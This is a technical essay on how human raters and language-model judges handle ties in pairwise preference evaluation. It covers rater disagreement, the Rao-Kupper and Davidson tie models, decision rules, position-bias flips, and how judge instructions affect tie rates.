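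Written answers are different because a reader can see that two texts are identical. The raters who watched the same video clip twice called every such pair a tie, as did the judges in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* when they compared identical answers. The food results are probably more relevant to pairs like the de Valois answers, which differ slightly but may be equally good. If people often name a winner on such pairs, a judge that correctly calls a tie will seem to be wrong.

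### How much recall can disagreement cost?

Let $q$ be the probability that a randomly chosen rater calls a given pair a tie. Some pairs have a high $q$ and others a low one. Now choose a pair at random and ask two independent raters about it. The first calls a tie with probability $E[q]$, the average of $q$ over all pairs. Both call a tie with probability $E[q^2]$. The share of the first rater's ties that the second also calls is therefore

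$$\text{tie recall} = \frac{E[q^2]}{E[q]} = E[q] + \frac{\text{Var}(q)}{E[q]}.$$

If everyone agreed on which pairs are ties, $q$ would be 0 or 1 for every pair and recall would be 100%. If every pair had the same $q$, recall would equal the tie rate, the same as calling ties at random at that rate.

Suppose $q$ is 0.40 for half the pairs and 0.05 for the rest. The tie rate is then 0.225, and $E[q^2]$ is $(0.16 + 0.0025)/2$, or about 0.081. One rater will therefore also label as ties 0.081/0.225, or 36%, of the pairs that another rater labels as ties. Disagreement between raters alone can thus lower tie recall to about one third, even for a judge that calls ties with the same probabilities as people do.

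This limit applies to one person predicting another, and a judge could do better. A judge given $q$ for every pair could call ties on all the pairs where $q$ is 0.40. That would find 89% of the human ties, but it would mean calling ties on half of all pairs, and only 40% of those calls would be right. If the judge called ties only as often as people do, on 22.5% of pairs, its best possible recall and precision would both be 40%. So disagreement doesn't cap recall by itself, but it does mean that a judge can find more ties only by calling more false ones.

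### MT-Bench

MT-Bench has enough repeated labels for a similar calculation. Its 58 human raters, mostly graduate students, compared answers from six models to 80 two-turn questions. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* reports how often two people agreed and how often GPT-4 agreed with a person, both including and excluding ties.

The last column gives the share of tie calls, by either side, that the other side matched. It is calculated from the published percentages and counts. For two people, this share is the same as tie recall.

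| | Agreement with ties | Agreement without ties | Tie calls matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| First turn: two people | 63% | 81% | 43% |
| First turn: GPT-4 and a person | 66% | 85% | 49% |
| Second turn: two people | 67% | 82% | 53% |
| Second turn: GPT-4 and a person | 66% | 85% | 47% |

Each number in the last column could be off by about 3 points because the published figures are rounded. GPT-4 did slightly better than a second person on the first turn and slightly worse on the second. On this dataset, then, a judge from 2023 matched people's ties about as well as other people did, which is evidence against the idea that model judges are especially bad at recognizing ties.

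However, the procedure helped GPT-4, which judged each pair twice with the answers in opposite orders, because inconsistent results counted as ties. The same calculation for Chatbot Arena votes gives a lower figure, 39%, but those pairs have no second voter for comparison.

### Experts and crowdworkers

MultiPref is a dataset of 10,461 comparisons, each labeled by two crowdworkers and two screened experts. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) found that the two experts disagreed on 50.1% of pairs. *ResponseRank* (2025), which left out pairs with very long texts, found that about 26% of individual labels are ties. That tie rate and the dataset's tilt toward the second answer suggest that labels drawn at random at the same rates would disagree on about 64% of pairs, so the experts' kappa is only about 0.2.

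Jha then looked at the 2,885 pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers. These should be relatively easy pairs, but the experts and crowdworkers still gave different labels on 23.6% of them. They picked opposite winners on 9.2%, and on the other 14.4% one group called a tie while the other picked a winner. Ties were therefore involved in 61% of the disagreements, close to the 63% among Casu and colleagues' annotators. When Jha compared MT-Bench's authors with recruited experts in the same way, on 246 items, the share was 72%.

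If most of this disagreement came from close calls, there should be less of it when one model is much better than the other. But Jha found that the two groups' majority labels differed on 48% of pairs between the most closely matched models and 51% of pairs between the least closely matched. This is weak evidence against the threshold account, because models of very different ability can still give equally good answers to an easy question. Jha also had to use a fixed rule to choose a label whenever a group's two members disagreed, which may have hidden a trend.

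How good a language-model judge seems also depends on who the raters are. Jha tested three such judges, and all of them agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 4 to 7 percentage points.

Similar tie rates don't show that people agree on which pairs are ties. In SummEval, three experts and five crowdworkers rated machine-written news summaries from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) turned these ratings into comparisons by averaging each person's four ratings of a summary and recording a tie when two summaries had the same average. Experts tied on 15.9% of pairs and crowdworkers on 13.9%, which the paper takes as a sign that both groups interpret the tie option similarly.

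But these raters had no tie option. Their ties arose when two sets of four ratings happened to have the same average, and how often that happens depends heavily on how coarse the scale is. Two groups could also each tie on 15% of pairs without sharing any ties. If their ties were independent, about 15% of the pairs tied in one group would also be tied in the other.

### A split vote is not a tie

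The average preference is 50% both when all annotators call a pair a tie and when they split evenly between the two options, so distinguishing these cases requires the individual votes. *DiRAFT* (2026), which evaluates synthetic financial transcripts, keeps both votes when two annotators disagree instead of recording two ties. Many datasets publish only a combined label, and some rules for combining votes turn a split into a tie.

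In Jha's analysis of MultiPref, experts and crowdworkers picked opposite winners on 29.8% of pairs when split votes were settled in favour of a winner where possible, but on only 2.5% when split votes were recorded as ties. The two experts disagree on half the pairs, so under the second rule at least half of the combined expert labels are ties, about twice the rate at which individuals call them. A judge trained on those labels would mostly learn to predict where two experts disagree.

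Forcing people to choose also loses information. If 60% of forced votes go to the first answer, there may have been no indifferent raters, or half the raters may have been indifferent and their votes happened to split 60 to 40 like everyone else's. *BayesJudge* proves that forced votes alone can't distinguish these cases.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines why people disagree in MultiPref and in HelpSteer2, where three to five people scored each answer. Annotators' preferences diverged on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, under a definition that excludes pairs with only ties or slight preferences. The paper sorts the causes into ten categories in four classes, and a pair could have several causes. The percentages below are for MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in that order.

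- Underspecified prompts (20% and 22%). One prompt told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a kind of database. One answer described what such a server does, while the other started acting like one.
- Response style, which includes length (38% and 44%), format (20% and 32%), aesthetic taste (14% and 22%) and technical complexity (10% and 10%).
- Refusals, which includes disagreements about safety, about the model's capabilities, about whether to refuse and about how to refuse. The last of these was common in MultiPref (20%) but absent from the HelpSteer2 sample.
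- Errors (14% and 24%), which some annotators may miss or consider less serious.

The researchers inferred these causes by reading the pairs, without asking the annotators. The categories explain opposite winners better than ties, but they may account for some ties too. For example, if one answer is much longer, a person who likes detail and a person who likes brevity will pick opposite winners, while someone who doesn't care about length may call a tie.

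Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models give two answers similar scores when annotators disagree about which is better. They measured how often a randomly chosen pair on which annotators disagreed had a smaller score difference than a randomly chosen pair on which they agreed. Guessing would get 50%, and standard reward models got 40 to 49%. Models trained on several annotators' labels to predict a range of scores for each answer did better.

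The standard models were less confident in a winner when most annotators had called a tie. On pairs where annotators agreed on a winner, a Bradley-Terry model trained on MultiPref gave its preferred answer an average 79% chance of winning. The average fell to 66% on pairs that most annotators had called ties, which was still too high.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern with a prompted language model. The table shows how often this judge named a winner:

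| Annotators' labels | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Most called a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Preferences diverged | 73.8% | 57.3% |

On MultiPref, the judge treated pairs that divided annotators almost exactly like pairs with an agreed winner. Zhang and colleagues argue that an ideal judge would call the divided pairs ties. That makes sense for a benchmark that shouldn't reward one group's taste over another's, but "tie" would then also mean that annotators disagreed. Such a judge would also often be wrong about individual annotators, many of whom did have a preference.

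### What disagreement can't explain

Some judges hardly ever call ties, and human disagreement can't explain why. A judge that reproduced human labels, disagreement included, would call ties about as often as people do. But the PersonaJudge models hardly ever called ties when they had no examples, although people often did on the same pairs.

Even with examples, those judges did worse than disagreement alone would predict. $E[q^2]$ can't be smaller than $E[q]^2$, so a second rater drawn at random from the same group must recover a share of the first rater's ties at least as large as the tie rate. For PersonaJudge, that share is at least 43.9% on harmlessness and 31.1% on helpfulness, but the judges recovered only 35.6% and 24.2%.

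The same judge can also have very different tie rates on the same pairs, depending on how it is asked to judge them. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge tied on 59.8% of 7,000 pairs when it scored each answer separately and on 3.9% when it compared the answers directly. Casu and colleagues' six judges tied on 22 to 42% of pairs when their verdicts came from separate scores. In other tests, where the prompt didn't offer a tie, the same models returned 7 ties in 75,766 verdicts.

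Separate scoring doesn't always produce many ties, though. In *ReFigBench* (2026), which tests how well AI systems rebuild scientific figures as editable slides, people often called ties, but the judge's two scores were rarely equal.

Judges also miss ties that most people agree on. Zhang and colleagues' judge named a winner on 43% of the MultiPref pairs that at least three of four annotators had called ties. Another person would presumably name a winner on some of these pairs too, perhaps a quarter or somewhat more, so disagreement between people would explain only part of the judge's 43%.

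## Why does even a well-fitted model seldom choose the tie?

Some judges hardly ever call ties. The way they turn probabilities into verdicts can sometimes explain this, but human disagreement can't. Suppose a judge gives the first answer a 38% chance of winning, the second 32% and a tie 30%. If it has to name one label, its best choice is the first answer. On 100 pairs like this, it would choose the first answer every time and miss about 30 ties, even if its probabilities were exactly right.

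Predicting the most likely of the three labels (the most-probable-label rule) gives the highest three-way accuracy that the probabilities allow. But this rule rarely predicts a tie, because when two answers are closely matched, either could still win, and the probability is split among all three labels. When the answers are perfectly matched, a tie is the most likely label only if its probability is above one third.

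A tie needs a higher probability to be the most likely label on an uneven pair than on an even one. If the stronger answer would get a share $s$ of the decisive labels, the tie is the most likely label only when its probability is above $s/(1+s)$. That threshold is 41% when decisive labels split 70 to 30, and 47% when they split 90 to 10. But ties usually become less likely as pairs become less even.

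Human labels often fall short of this. When one of Casu and colleagues' annotators called a tie, another annotator did so only about 40% of the time. A 40% chance is enough to make a tie the most likely label when the decisive labels split evenly, but not when they split 70 to 30.

### Typewriter ribbons

A 1958 experiment shows the same thing in real data. Thirty secretaries compared five brands of typewriter ribbon in pairs and could answer "no preference". *Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data* (Agresti, 1992) reprints the counts, which several statisticians had used to illustrate their models of ties.

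"No preference" made up 43 of the 300 answers, or 14%, and never more than 6 of the 30 answers on any pair of brands. Even for brands 1 and 5, which split the decisive answers 13 to 13, only four secretaries had no preference. Someone who knew these counts and had to predict each answer would do best by always naming the more popular brand in each pair. They would be right 191 times out of 300, or 64%, but would predict none of the 43 ties.

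This result depends partly on how many labels there are. The secretaries actually used a seven-point scale, with strong, moderate and mild preferences in each direction. On that scale, "no preference" and a mild preference for brand 5 were the joint most common answers for brands 2 and 5, with six votes each. Splitting a win into several labels leaves less probability for each. A judge with five options, such as the one in *Chatbot Arena*, could therefore name a tie on a pair where it would have named a winner with only three.

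### The Rao-Kupper model

Statisticians have two standard ways of adding ties to the Bradley-Terry model. Both use the difference between the two scores, $d = r(y_1) - r(y_2)$, and one extra number, $\nu$, which controls how common ties are.

Rao and Kupper's model, from 1967, starts from the limits of perception. As Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) recount in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Rao and Kupper reasoned that some people's "sense of perception is not sharp enough" to detect a small difference. In their model, a rater perceives $d$ plus some random noise, and calls a tie if the perceived difference is smaller in size than a threshold $\eta$. This is the same idea as in *iSplit LBI*, but with one threshold for everyone. If the noise follows the logistic distribution, the bell-shaped curve behind the Bradley-Terry formula, and $\nu = e^{\eta}$, then

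$$P(\text{first}) = \frac{1}{1+\nu e^{-d}}, \qquad P(\text{second}) = \frac{1}{1+\nu e^{d}},$$

$$P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu^2-1}{(1+\nu e^{-d})(1+\nu e^{d})}.$$

With a threshold of zero, $\nu$ is 1, ties have probability zero, and the formulas reduce to Bradley-Terry.

### The Davidson model

Davidson's 1970 model requires the ratio of the two win probabilities to equal the ratio of the answers' strengths, $e^{r}$, whether or not ties are allowed. The Rao-Kupper model breaks this rule. With $\nu = 1.8$ and $d = 1$, one answer is 2.7 times as strong as the other but 3.5 times as likely to win.

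Davidson kept the rule and added that the probability of a tie should be proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities, which is the square root of their product. The three outcomes then have weights $e^{r(y_1)}$, $e^{r(y_2)}$ and $\nu\sqrt{e^{r(y_1)}e^{r(y_2)}}$. Dividing all three by the square root leaves only the difference:

$$P(\text{first}) = \frac{e^{d/2}}{D}, \qquad P(\text{second}) = \frac{e^{-d/2}}{D}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu}{D},$$

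where $D = e^{d/2} + e^{-d/2} + \nu$. Here $\nu = 0$ gives Bradley-Terry. Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019), in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*, point out that the outcomes also follow Bradley-Terry exactly, for any $\nu$, if one looks only at comparisons that didn't end in a tie.

The two values of $\nu$ are on different scales. The table uses 1.8 for Rao-Kupper and 0.8 for Davidson because these give the same probability of a tie on an evenly matched pair. Each cell shows the probabilities of a win for the first answer, a tie, and a win for the second.

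| Score difference $d$ | Rao-Kupper, $\nu = 1.8$ | Davidson, $\nu = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.7 / 28.6 / 35.7% | 35.7 / 28.6 / 35.7% |
| 1 | 60.2 / 22.9 / 17.0% | 54.0 / 26.2 / 19.9% |
| 2 | 80.4 / 12.6 / 7.0% | 69.9 / 20.6 / 9.5% |
| 3 | 91.8 / 5.5 / 2.7% | 81.4 / 14.5 / 4.1% |

In both models, ties are most likely when the scores are equal, but under Davidson they become rare more slowly as the gap between scores grows. In practice, the choice of model matters little if the scores are fitted along with $\nu$, because the gaps between scores can grow or shrink to compensate. On 1.37 million Arena votes, *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* reports a log loss of 1.0095 for Rao-Kupper and 1.0100 for Davidson.

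The two models are also more similar than their origins suggest. *A General Pairwise Comparison Model for Extremely Sparse Networks* (2020) describes both as three-label cases of standard models for ordered scales, with the tie as the middle label between a loss and a win.

### When is the tie the likeliest label?

Under Rao-Kupper, when two answers are equally strong ($d = 0$), each wins with probability $1/(\nu+1)$ and they tie with probability $(\nu-1)/(\nu+1)$. A tie is more likely than either win only if $\nu$ is above 2. With $\nu = 1.8$, a tie has probability 28.6% and each win has probability 35.7%. As $d$ moves away from 0, a tie becomes less likely and a win for the stronger answer becomes more likely, so a judge with this $\nu$ that always picks the most probable label never calls a tie.

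If $\nu$ is above 2, the tie still leads only on close pairs. Suppose that the first answer is the stronger one. Dividing $P(\text{tie})$ by $P(\text{first})$ gives $(\nu^2-1)/(1+\nu e^{d})$, and this is above 1 only if $\nu e^{d} < \nu^2 - 2$. By symmetry, the tie leads when

$$|d| < \ln\frac{\nu^2-2}{\nu}.$$

With $\nu = 2.5$, evenly matched pairs are ties 42.9% of the time, and the judge calls a tie only when $|d|$ is below 0.53. The rater's threshold of perception, $\eta$, is higher, at $\ln 2.5$, or 0.92. A true difference of 0.7 is below this threshold, but the judge should still name a winner, because noise makes the rater perceive a larger difference often enough that a win for the better answer is the most likely label.

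The Davidson condition is simpler. An even pair is a tie with probability $\nu/(2+\nu)$, so $\nu$ has to be above 1. For any other pair, one compares the weights $\nu$ and $e^{|d|/2}$, and the tie leads when

$$|d| < 2\ln\nu.$$

With $\nu = 1.5$, evenly matched pairs are again ties 42.9% of the time, but the judge now calls a tie whenever the difference is at most 0.81, instead of 0.53.

A gap like this can change published results. Chen, Yang and colleagues tested both models on pairs of machine translations from Chinese into English. Half the pairs were ties, each made up of the two different translations of a sentence with the closest automatic quality scores. They set $\nu$ so that an even pair would tie half the time, which is 3 for Rao-Kupper and 2 for Davidson in the notation used here. The formulas above then give tie thresholds of 0.85 and 1.39.

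They applied both rules to the same score differences, from a model trained only on pairs with a clear winner. Switching from Rao-Kupper to Davidson raised tie recall from 33.1% to 46.3% and lowered accuracy on the clear pairs from 87.1% to 84.4%. The 13-point difference in tie recall therefore comes entirely from the rule that converts scores into verdicts.

### The right number of ties, none of them named

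A model can also predict the number of ties correctly without ever choosing a tie. Butler and Whelan (2000) note in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* that fitting the Davidson model by maximum likelihood makes the expected number of ties equal the observed number. For the Arena votes above, 20.4% of which are ties, the expected number is therefore about 280,000.

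The fitted model almost certainly never predicts a tie, judging by a rough estimate of $\nu$ from the published figures. If all pairs of chatbots were equally mismatched, the published tie rate of 20.4% and log loss of 1.01 would mean that decisive votes split about 67 to 33 and that $\nu$ is about 0.55. At that value, the model would give an evenly matched pair about a 22% chance of a tie and each chatbot a 39% chance of winning. A tie would be the most likely outcome for such a pair only if $\nu$ were above 1. With $\nu$ at 1, a 20.4% tie rate would require decisive votes to split about 93 to 7, and the log loss would be about 0.71. Real pairs vary in how mismatched they are, but the gap between 0.71 and 1.01 is too wide for that variation to matter much.

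This holds when all pairs share a single $\nu$. Letting the tie term vary by pair fits the Arena ties better and could make the tie the most likely label for some pairs. Chess gives a reason to expect such variation, since *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (2025) finds that draws are more likely between two strong players than between two equally matched weaker ones.

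Because of the one-third requirement, it also matters how analysts treat "both are bad" votes. Merging them with plain ties raises the tie rate in the log of 1.8 million Arena votes from 18.7% to 35.7%. If evenly matched pairs tied at exactly these average rates, a tie would be their most likely outcome only after merging. Two studies of the same judge and the same votes could therefore report very different tie recall because they cleaned the data differently.

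### A judge with perfect probabilities

In the earlier example, a rater has a 40% chance of calling a tie on half the pairs (the close pairs) and a 5% chance on the rest (the clear pairs), so 22.5% of labels are ties. If the first answer wins 42% of the time on close pairs and 90% on clear pairs, the second answer wins 18% and 5% of the time, respectively.

A judge that assigns exactly these probabilities is perfectly calibrated. Under the most-probable-label rule, it picks the first answer on every pair, so its tie recall is zero. Its three-way accuracy is the average of 90% and 42%, or 66%, which is the highest possible with the same information.

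The table compares it with three alternatives. The "uninformed" judge predicts winners equally well but gives every pair the same 22.5% chance of a tie. The second person draws each pair's label at random from the true probabilities, like another rater from the same population.

| | Three-way accuracy | Tie recall | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact probabilities, likeliest label | 66% | 0% | 0.717 |
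| Uninformed about ties, likeliest label | 66% | 0% | 0.814 |
| Second person | 59% | 36% | not applicable |
| Exact probabilities, tie on all close pairs | 65% | 89% | 0.717 |

The first two judges give the same verdict on every pair, so no measure based on verdicts can distinguish them, even though only one can identify which pairs are likely to be ties. Both have zero tie recall, yet both predict a person's label more often than another person would.

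The last row shows that a tie recall of zero can depend on a small difference in probability. On the close pairs, a win for the first answer is only 2 percentage points more likely than a tie. Predicting a tie for all of them would raise tie recall to 89% and lower accuracy by 1 point. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how the verdicts will be used, and changing the rule gives the judge no new information about ties.

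Log loss does distinguish the first two judges. Scoring only the probability that each judge gave to "tie" or "not a tie" is even more informative, because it isolates the part of the loss that concerns ties. On that measure, the informed judge has a loss of 0.436 and the uninformed one has 0.533, which is the same as predicting the overall tie rate for every pair. A judge whose loss isn't below 0.533 hasn't shown any ability to recognise ties. The Kaggle competition's scores didn't separate out this part of the loss.

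A calibration plot also helps, but it is easy to misread. It groups pairs by their predicted chance of a tie and shows how often each group was tied. The informed judge has two points on the plot, at 5% and 40%, and the uninformed judge has one, at 22.5%. All three points lie exactly on the diagonal, so both judges are calibrated. The distance between the informed judge's predictions distinguishes it from the uninformed judge.

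### Draws in football

Football forecasting has the same problem, because draws are common but rarely the most likely outcome. In *Combining Machine Learning and Human Experts to Predict Match Outcomes in Football* (2020), three of four models identified none of the 75 draws in the test set. The best of several methods compared in *Player-Team Heterogeneous Interaction Graph Transformer for Soccer Outcome Prediction* (2025) got only 37% of draws right. The paper's new method was right on 58% of wins and 68% of losses. Draws may be hard to recognise because their characteristics lie between those of wins and losses, as the paper suggests, but always choosing the most probable label would produce low figures for draws even if they weren't.

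*WorldCup Arena* (Wang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) asked six language models to predict all 104 matches of the 2026 World Cup before kickoff. 27 matches were level after 90 minutes, but each model predicted only 8 to 14 draws. The models earned points for naming the correct result, so they should have predicted a draw only when it was the most likely result, usually in far fewer than 27 matches. The paper, though, treats the low number of predicted draws as excessive caution.

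The tournament's baseline supports this. It always picked the bookmaker's favourite, so it never predicted a draw, and it was right on 64.4% of matches. Only one of the six models did better, by two matches, and two did equally well. Predicting more draws would have made the models look more realistic, but would have made them more accurate only if they could tell which matches would be drawn.

Forecasts that give probabilities allow a better test. *Forecast Sports Outcomes under Efficient Market Hypothesis* (2026) turns the odds of five bookmakers into probabilities, then adds up the draw probabilities to get an expected number of draws. For every bookmaker, two standard statistical models gave totals that didn't differ significantly from the actual number, even though draws tended to be longshots. These models and the paper's own new model might all rarely name a draw, but only the new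 one gave draws too little probability. Matching the total is still a weak test, because a model that gave every match the same chance of a draw could also pass it.

### Reading a low tie recall

Some experiments make a tie even harder to choose. In PersonaJudge, the model first decides whether the annotator had a preference at all. This sets the tie against both wins combined, so a model that picks the likelier option predicts a tie only if its probability is above 50%. Suppose a tie has a 40% chance and each response has a 30% chance of winning. A judge choosing among three labels would pick the tie and be right 40% of the time, while a judge answering PersonaJudge's two questions would pick a winner and be right only 30% of the time.

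This could partly explain why the models hardly ever called ties on harmlessness pairs when they had no examples. A model that used the overall tie rate of 43.9% as the chance of a tie for every annotator and pair should always have answered that the annotator had a preference. A model that put the chance at zero would have given the same answers, so the lack of tie calls doesn't show whether a model rated ties as unlikely.

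The most-probable-label rule is a much weaker explanation for missed ties when most people agree on a tie, as on the MultiPref pairs where Zhang and colleagues' prompted judge often named a winner anyway. On most of those pairs, the chance that another annotator would call a tie was probably above one half, which would make a tie the most probable label. A judge with accurate probabilities following this rule would have called ties on most of them.

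## Where do a judge's own ties come from?

Five of the six judges that Casu and colleagues tested called ties more often than the human annotators did. A judge's tie can come from its scoring scale, the order of the two answers or the wording of its instructions, and these ties may fall on different pairs from the ones people call ties.

### Coarse scores

A judge that scores each answer separately ties whenever two scores are equal. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values. It tied on 66.5% of pairs of comparable answers, while the dataset's reference scores tied on 16.1%.

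Twenty values might seem enough to separate most pairs. If the judge gives score $k$ to a share $s_k$ of answers, and the two scores in a pair are independent, then

$$P(\text{tie}) = \sum_k s_k^2.$$

If a judge's scores take 20 equally common values, the chance of a tie is only 5%. But answers to the same prompt tend to get similar scores, and 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores was between prompts. If the judge gives 80% of the answers to a prompt one score and the other 20% a second score, the chance of a tie is 68%.

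In many of these ties, the judge could detect a difference when it compared the answers directly. Direct comparison cut its tie rate on 7,000 pairs from 59.8% to 3.9%, even though the judge could still call a tie. Of the roughly 4,190 pairs that tied under separate scoring, only about one in eight was also a tie in the reference. On the other 3,662, direct comparison picked the reference's winner 78.5% of the time. Its accuracy was 66.3% when the reference scores were close and 94.1% when they were far apart.

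Direct comparison didn't find the real ties either. The published figures imply that it named a winner on at least 60% of the pairs that both separate scoring and the reference had tied. (A tie in the reference only means that two stored scores were equal, so people might have named a winner on some of these pairs too.)

*IDEAREWARD* (Xin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect of the rating scale across 21 models that score research proposals. Language-model judges limited to whole-number ratings had tie rates that "often exceed 40–60%", where a tie means that both proposals in a pair got the same score. Reward models with decimal scores tied far less often, and the two trained for the paper had ties on about 1% of pairs or fewer.

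Reward models with low tie rates can still be poor at picking winners. Xin and colleagues' benchmark includes pairs of proposals, one taken from an accepted conference paper and the other from a rejected one. General-purpose reward models scored 48 to 52% on these pairs, which is about chance, while GPT-5.5 scored 58%. Because a tie earns half credit, a judge that tied on half the pairs would have to be right on 66% of the others to score 58%. Like IsoVRBench, the benchmark has no true ties, so it can't test whether any of these models would recognise one.

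### Verdicts that flip with the order

Many language-model judges favour an answer because of its position in the prompt. To guard against this, evaluators often run each comparison twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and record a tie if the winner changes. GPT-4's ties on MT-Bench came partly from this rule.

There is a reasonable argument for it. Suppose that a judge sees the first answer as better by $d$ and adds a bonus $b$ to whichever answer comes first. It picks the first answer in the original order if $d + b > 0$, and in the reversed order if $d - b > 0$. The winner therefore changes when

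$$|d| < |b|.$$

In this model, the position bias acts as a tie threshold, and the judge flips on the pairs it finds closest. But $b$ need not equal the difference that people consider too small to matter. A judge with no position bias and a slight but stable preference for confidence figures would pick the same de Valois answer both times and never record a tie. A judge that guessed at random would "tie" on half of all pairs, and one that always chose the first position would "tie" on every pair.

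*When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied this rule to four small open models that judged which of two passages was more relevant to a search query. The models had to pick a passage each time. Human assessors had given one passage in every pair a higher grade, so no pair was a tie by the human labels. The models still "tied" on 24 to 45% of the pairs.

The flips were more common when the two grades were closer, as expected from the threshold argument, but they also occurred on nearly a third of the pairs that matched one of the best passages with an unacceptable one. On about 75% of the "tied" pairs, the model seemed confident both times, giving its choice a probability above 95% in each order even though the two choices contradicted each other. When the models picked the same passage in both orders, they were right 85 to 93% of the time, so discarding flips is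 a sensible way to avoid bad verdicts, but a flip doesn't show that the two passages are equally good.

*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) separated flips from ties that the judge chose itself. Four judges compared 1,200 pairs of summaries of news articles, with all summaries kept to about a tenth of the article's length. When the judges had to pick a winner, the pairs on which they flipped were only about a tenth of a standard deviation more similar in meaning, on an automatic measure, than the pairs on which they were consistent.

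When judges had an "Equal" option, the answers in pairs they called Equal in both orders were more similar to each other than the answers in pairs where they named a winner both times, by nearly 0.4 standard deviations. An explicit tie therefore seems to be more informative about the answers than a flip is. This evidence is indirect, because two similar texts can differ in quality and Zarei and colleagues collected no human labels.

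Flips also depended on where the article was in the prompt. Most judges favoured whichever summary was next to the article. Moving the article from before the summaries to after them cut DeepSeek-V3.1's flips from 53.2% to 32.7% of pairs, but raised GPT-5-mini's from 27.1% to 48.6%. If these flips were recorded as ties, many of the same pairs would become ties, or stop being ties, only because the layout changed.

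Adding an "Equal" option didn't reliably make the judges more consistent, because some called a pair Equal in one order and named a winner in the other. DeepSeek-V3.1 hardly ever used the option, but its flip rate with the article first rose from 53.2% to 69.8% when the option was added.

### Instructions to ignore citations

A judge's instructions can also create ties, sometimes on purpose. Language-model judges often pick the answer that displays its sources, even if the sources add nothing. A common remedy is to tell the judge to ignore citations and formatting, so that it calls a tie when two answers differ in nothing else. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) tested whether this instruction also produces ties between answers that differ in quality.

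Their benchmark, TraceJudgeBench, pairs a plain answer with one that has citation-like features such as source titles and excerpts. Most of the questions need more than one fact to answer. Three groups of pairs give a tie three different meanings:

- Equivalent pairs have the same content, and only the citations differ. A tie is correct. Two annotators both called 183 of 200 naturally occurring pairs of this kind equivalent.
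- Soft pairs have the same final answer and main evidence, but the plain answer is slightly more specific. Annotators called ties on 96 of 100, and both preferred the plain answer on only one. A judge's tie here may reflect the same uncertainty that people have.
- Moderate pairs have the same correct final answer, but the cited answer leaves out or weakens a necessary step. Both annotators preferred the plain answer on 91 of 100. A tie usually means that the judge has lost a difference that people can see.

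In one moderate pair, the question is where the descendants of the Black Seminoles settled. Both answers give Coahuila, Mexico, and include evidence about a group called the Mascogos, but only the plain answer explains how the Mascogos are connected to the Black Seminoles.

When asked only which answer was better, GPT-5.5 chose the cited version in 85.8% of the equivalent pairs built from these questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 50.9%, and DeepSeek V4-Flash in 47.2%. Under strict instructions, all three judged every one of these pairs a tie, which removed the bias.

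Zhao and colleagues then tested the soft and moderate pairs with five increasingly strict sets of instructions. Each cell shows the tie rate on soft pairs, then on moderate pairs. The annotators' rates were 96% and 9%.

| Instruction to the judge | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the better answer, or a tie if they are equally good | 32.2 / 0% | 51.5 / 0% | 70.0 / 0.5% |
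| Don't prefer an answer just because it looks cited | 78.5 / 0% | 80.5 / 2.5% | 97.5 / 3.0% |
| Ignore citation format, length and polish | 99.5 / 1.0% | 93.0 / 9.0% | 98.0 / 17.0% |
| Judge correctness first, then completeness of support | 99.0 / 1.0% | 98.5 / 28.5% | 99.0 / 21.0% |
| Call a tie if both final answers are correct and the same | 100 / 98.0% | 100 / 89.0% | 99.5 / 85.0% |

The bottom row is weak evidence that the judges failed, because their instructions were to call a tie even when one answer had better support, and they mostly did. Zhao and colleagues treat this condition as a stress test.

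The fourth instruction is more informative because it told the judges to separate two correct answers by how completely each was supported. Claude still tied on 28.5% of the moderate pairs and DeepSeek on 21.0%, although both had almost always picked the better answer under the first instruction. Gemma-3-12B, an open model, tied 3% of the time under the third instruction and 57% under the fourth. These judges could detect the difference, but the warnings about presentation seem to have led them to discount it. In a separate test, they still chose a correct answer over a wrong one at least 93% of the time, so checking them only on clear errors would have missed the problem.

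GPT-5.5 is an exception. Under the third and fourth instructions, it tied on at least 99% of soft pairs and 1% of moderate ones, close to the annotators' rates. A strong judge with suitable instructions can therefore put most of its ties in the right group. The task may have been easier than it looks, though, because Zhao and colleagues built the pairs partly from templates, and patterns in the wording could reveal which answer was weaker.

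Claude's and DeepSeek's ties within the moderate group were close to random. Under the fourth instruction, Claude tied on 42 of the 100 moderate pairs and DeepSeek on 33, presumably counting a tie in either order. The reported tie precision was 11.9% for Claude and 15.2% for DeepSeek, so each found 5 of the 9 human ties. The same number of ties placed at random would have found about 4 for Claude and 3 for DeepSeek. With so few human ties, the judges' small advantage could easily be luck.

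Combining the two groups would hide this. The judge and the annotators both call nearly every soft pair a tie, so Claude's tie precision over all 200 pairs would be around 70%. The same judge can look good or bad at ties depending on the mix of pairs in the benchmark.

A single requirement in the prompt can largely determine how often a judge declares a tie. Zhao and colleagues reworded the fourth instruction for Claude and tested it on 50 pairs of answers about financial reports, in which the weaker answer skips a step of the calculation. A faithful rewording produced no ties, while a version that required a tie whenever the final answers matched produced a tie on every pair.

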